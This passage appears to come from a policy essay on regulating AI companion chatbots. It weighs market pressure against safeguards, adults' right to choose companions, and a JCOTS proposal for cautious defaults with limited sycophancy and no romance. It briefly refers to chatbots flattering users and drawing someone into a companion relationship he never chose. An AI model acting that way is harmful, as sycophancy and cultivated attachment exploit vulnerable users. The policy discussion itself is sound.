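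Competition discourages companies from adding safeguards. In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI gave developers wide latitude partly because it expected those with overly restrictive rules to lose out in an open market. The same reasoning applies to protective rules. If one companion app ends conversations at midnight and a rival app doesn't, the first will probably lose some of its most attached users. A legal requirement on both apps would remove that disadvantage, which is a better argument for regulation than claiming that companies want to harm people.

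Adults have a serious claim to choose their own AI companions, since most users come to no obvious harm and many find them comforting. In a Reddit post quoted by the Taipei Times, one user wrote that the old ChatGPT had helped them through some of the darkest periods of their life. The US Constitution may also support this claim. JCOTS notes that the First Amendment protects a right to listen as well as to speak, though it is too early to know whether courts will apply that right to chatbots.

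JCOTS's compromise is to make the cautious version the default. A new user would get a chatbot with limited sycophancy, no romance and few humanlike features, and could create an account to unlock the rest. This would do little for someone who wants an AI girlfriend, because he would change the settings right away. It could do more for people like Brooks, who asked about pi and never chose to have a companion.
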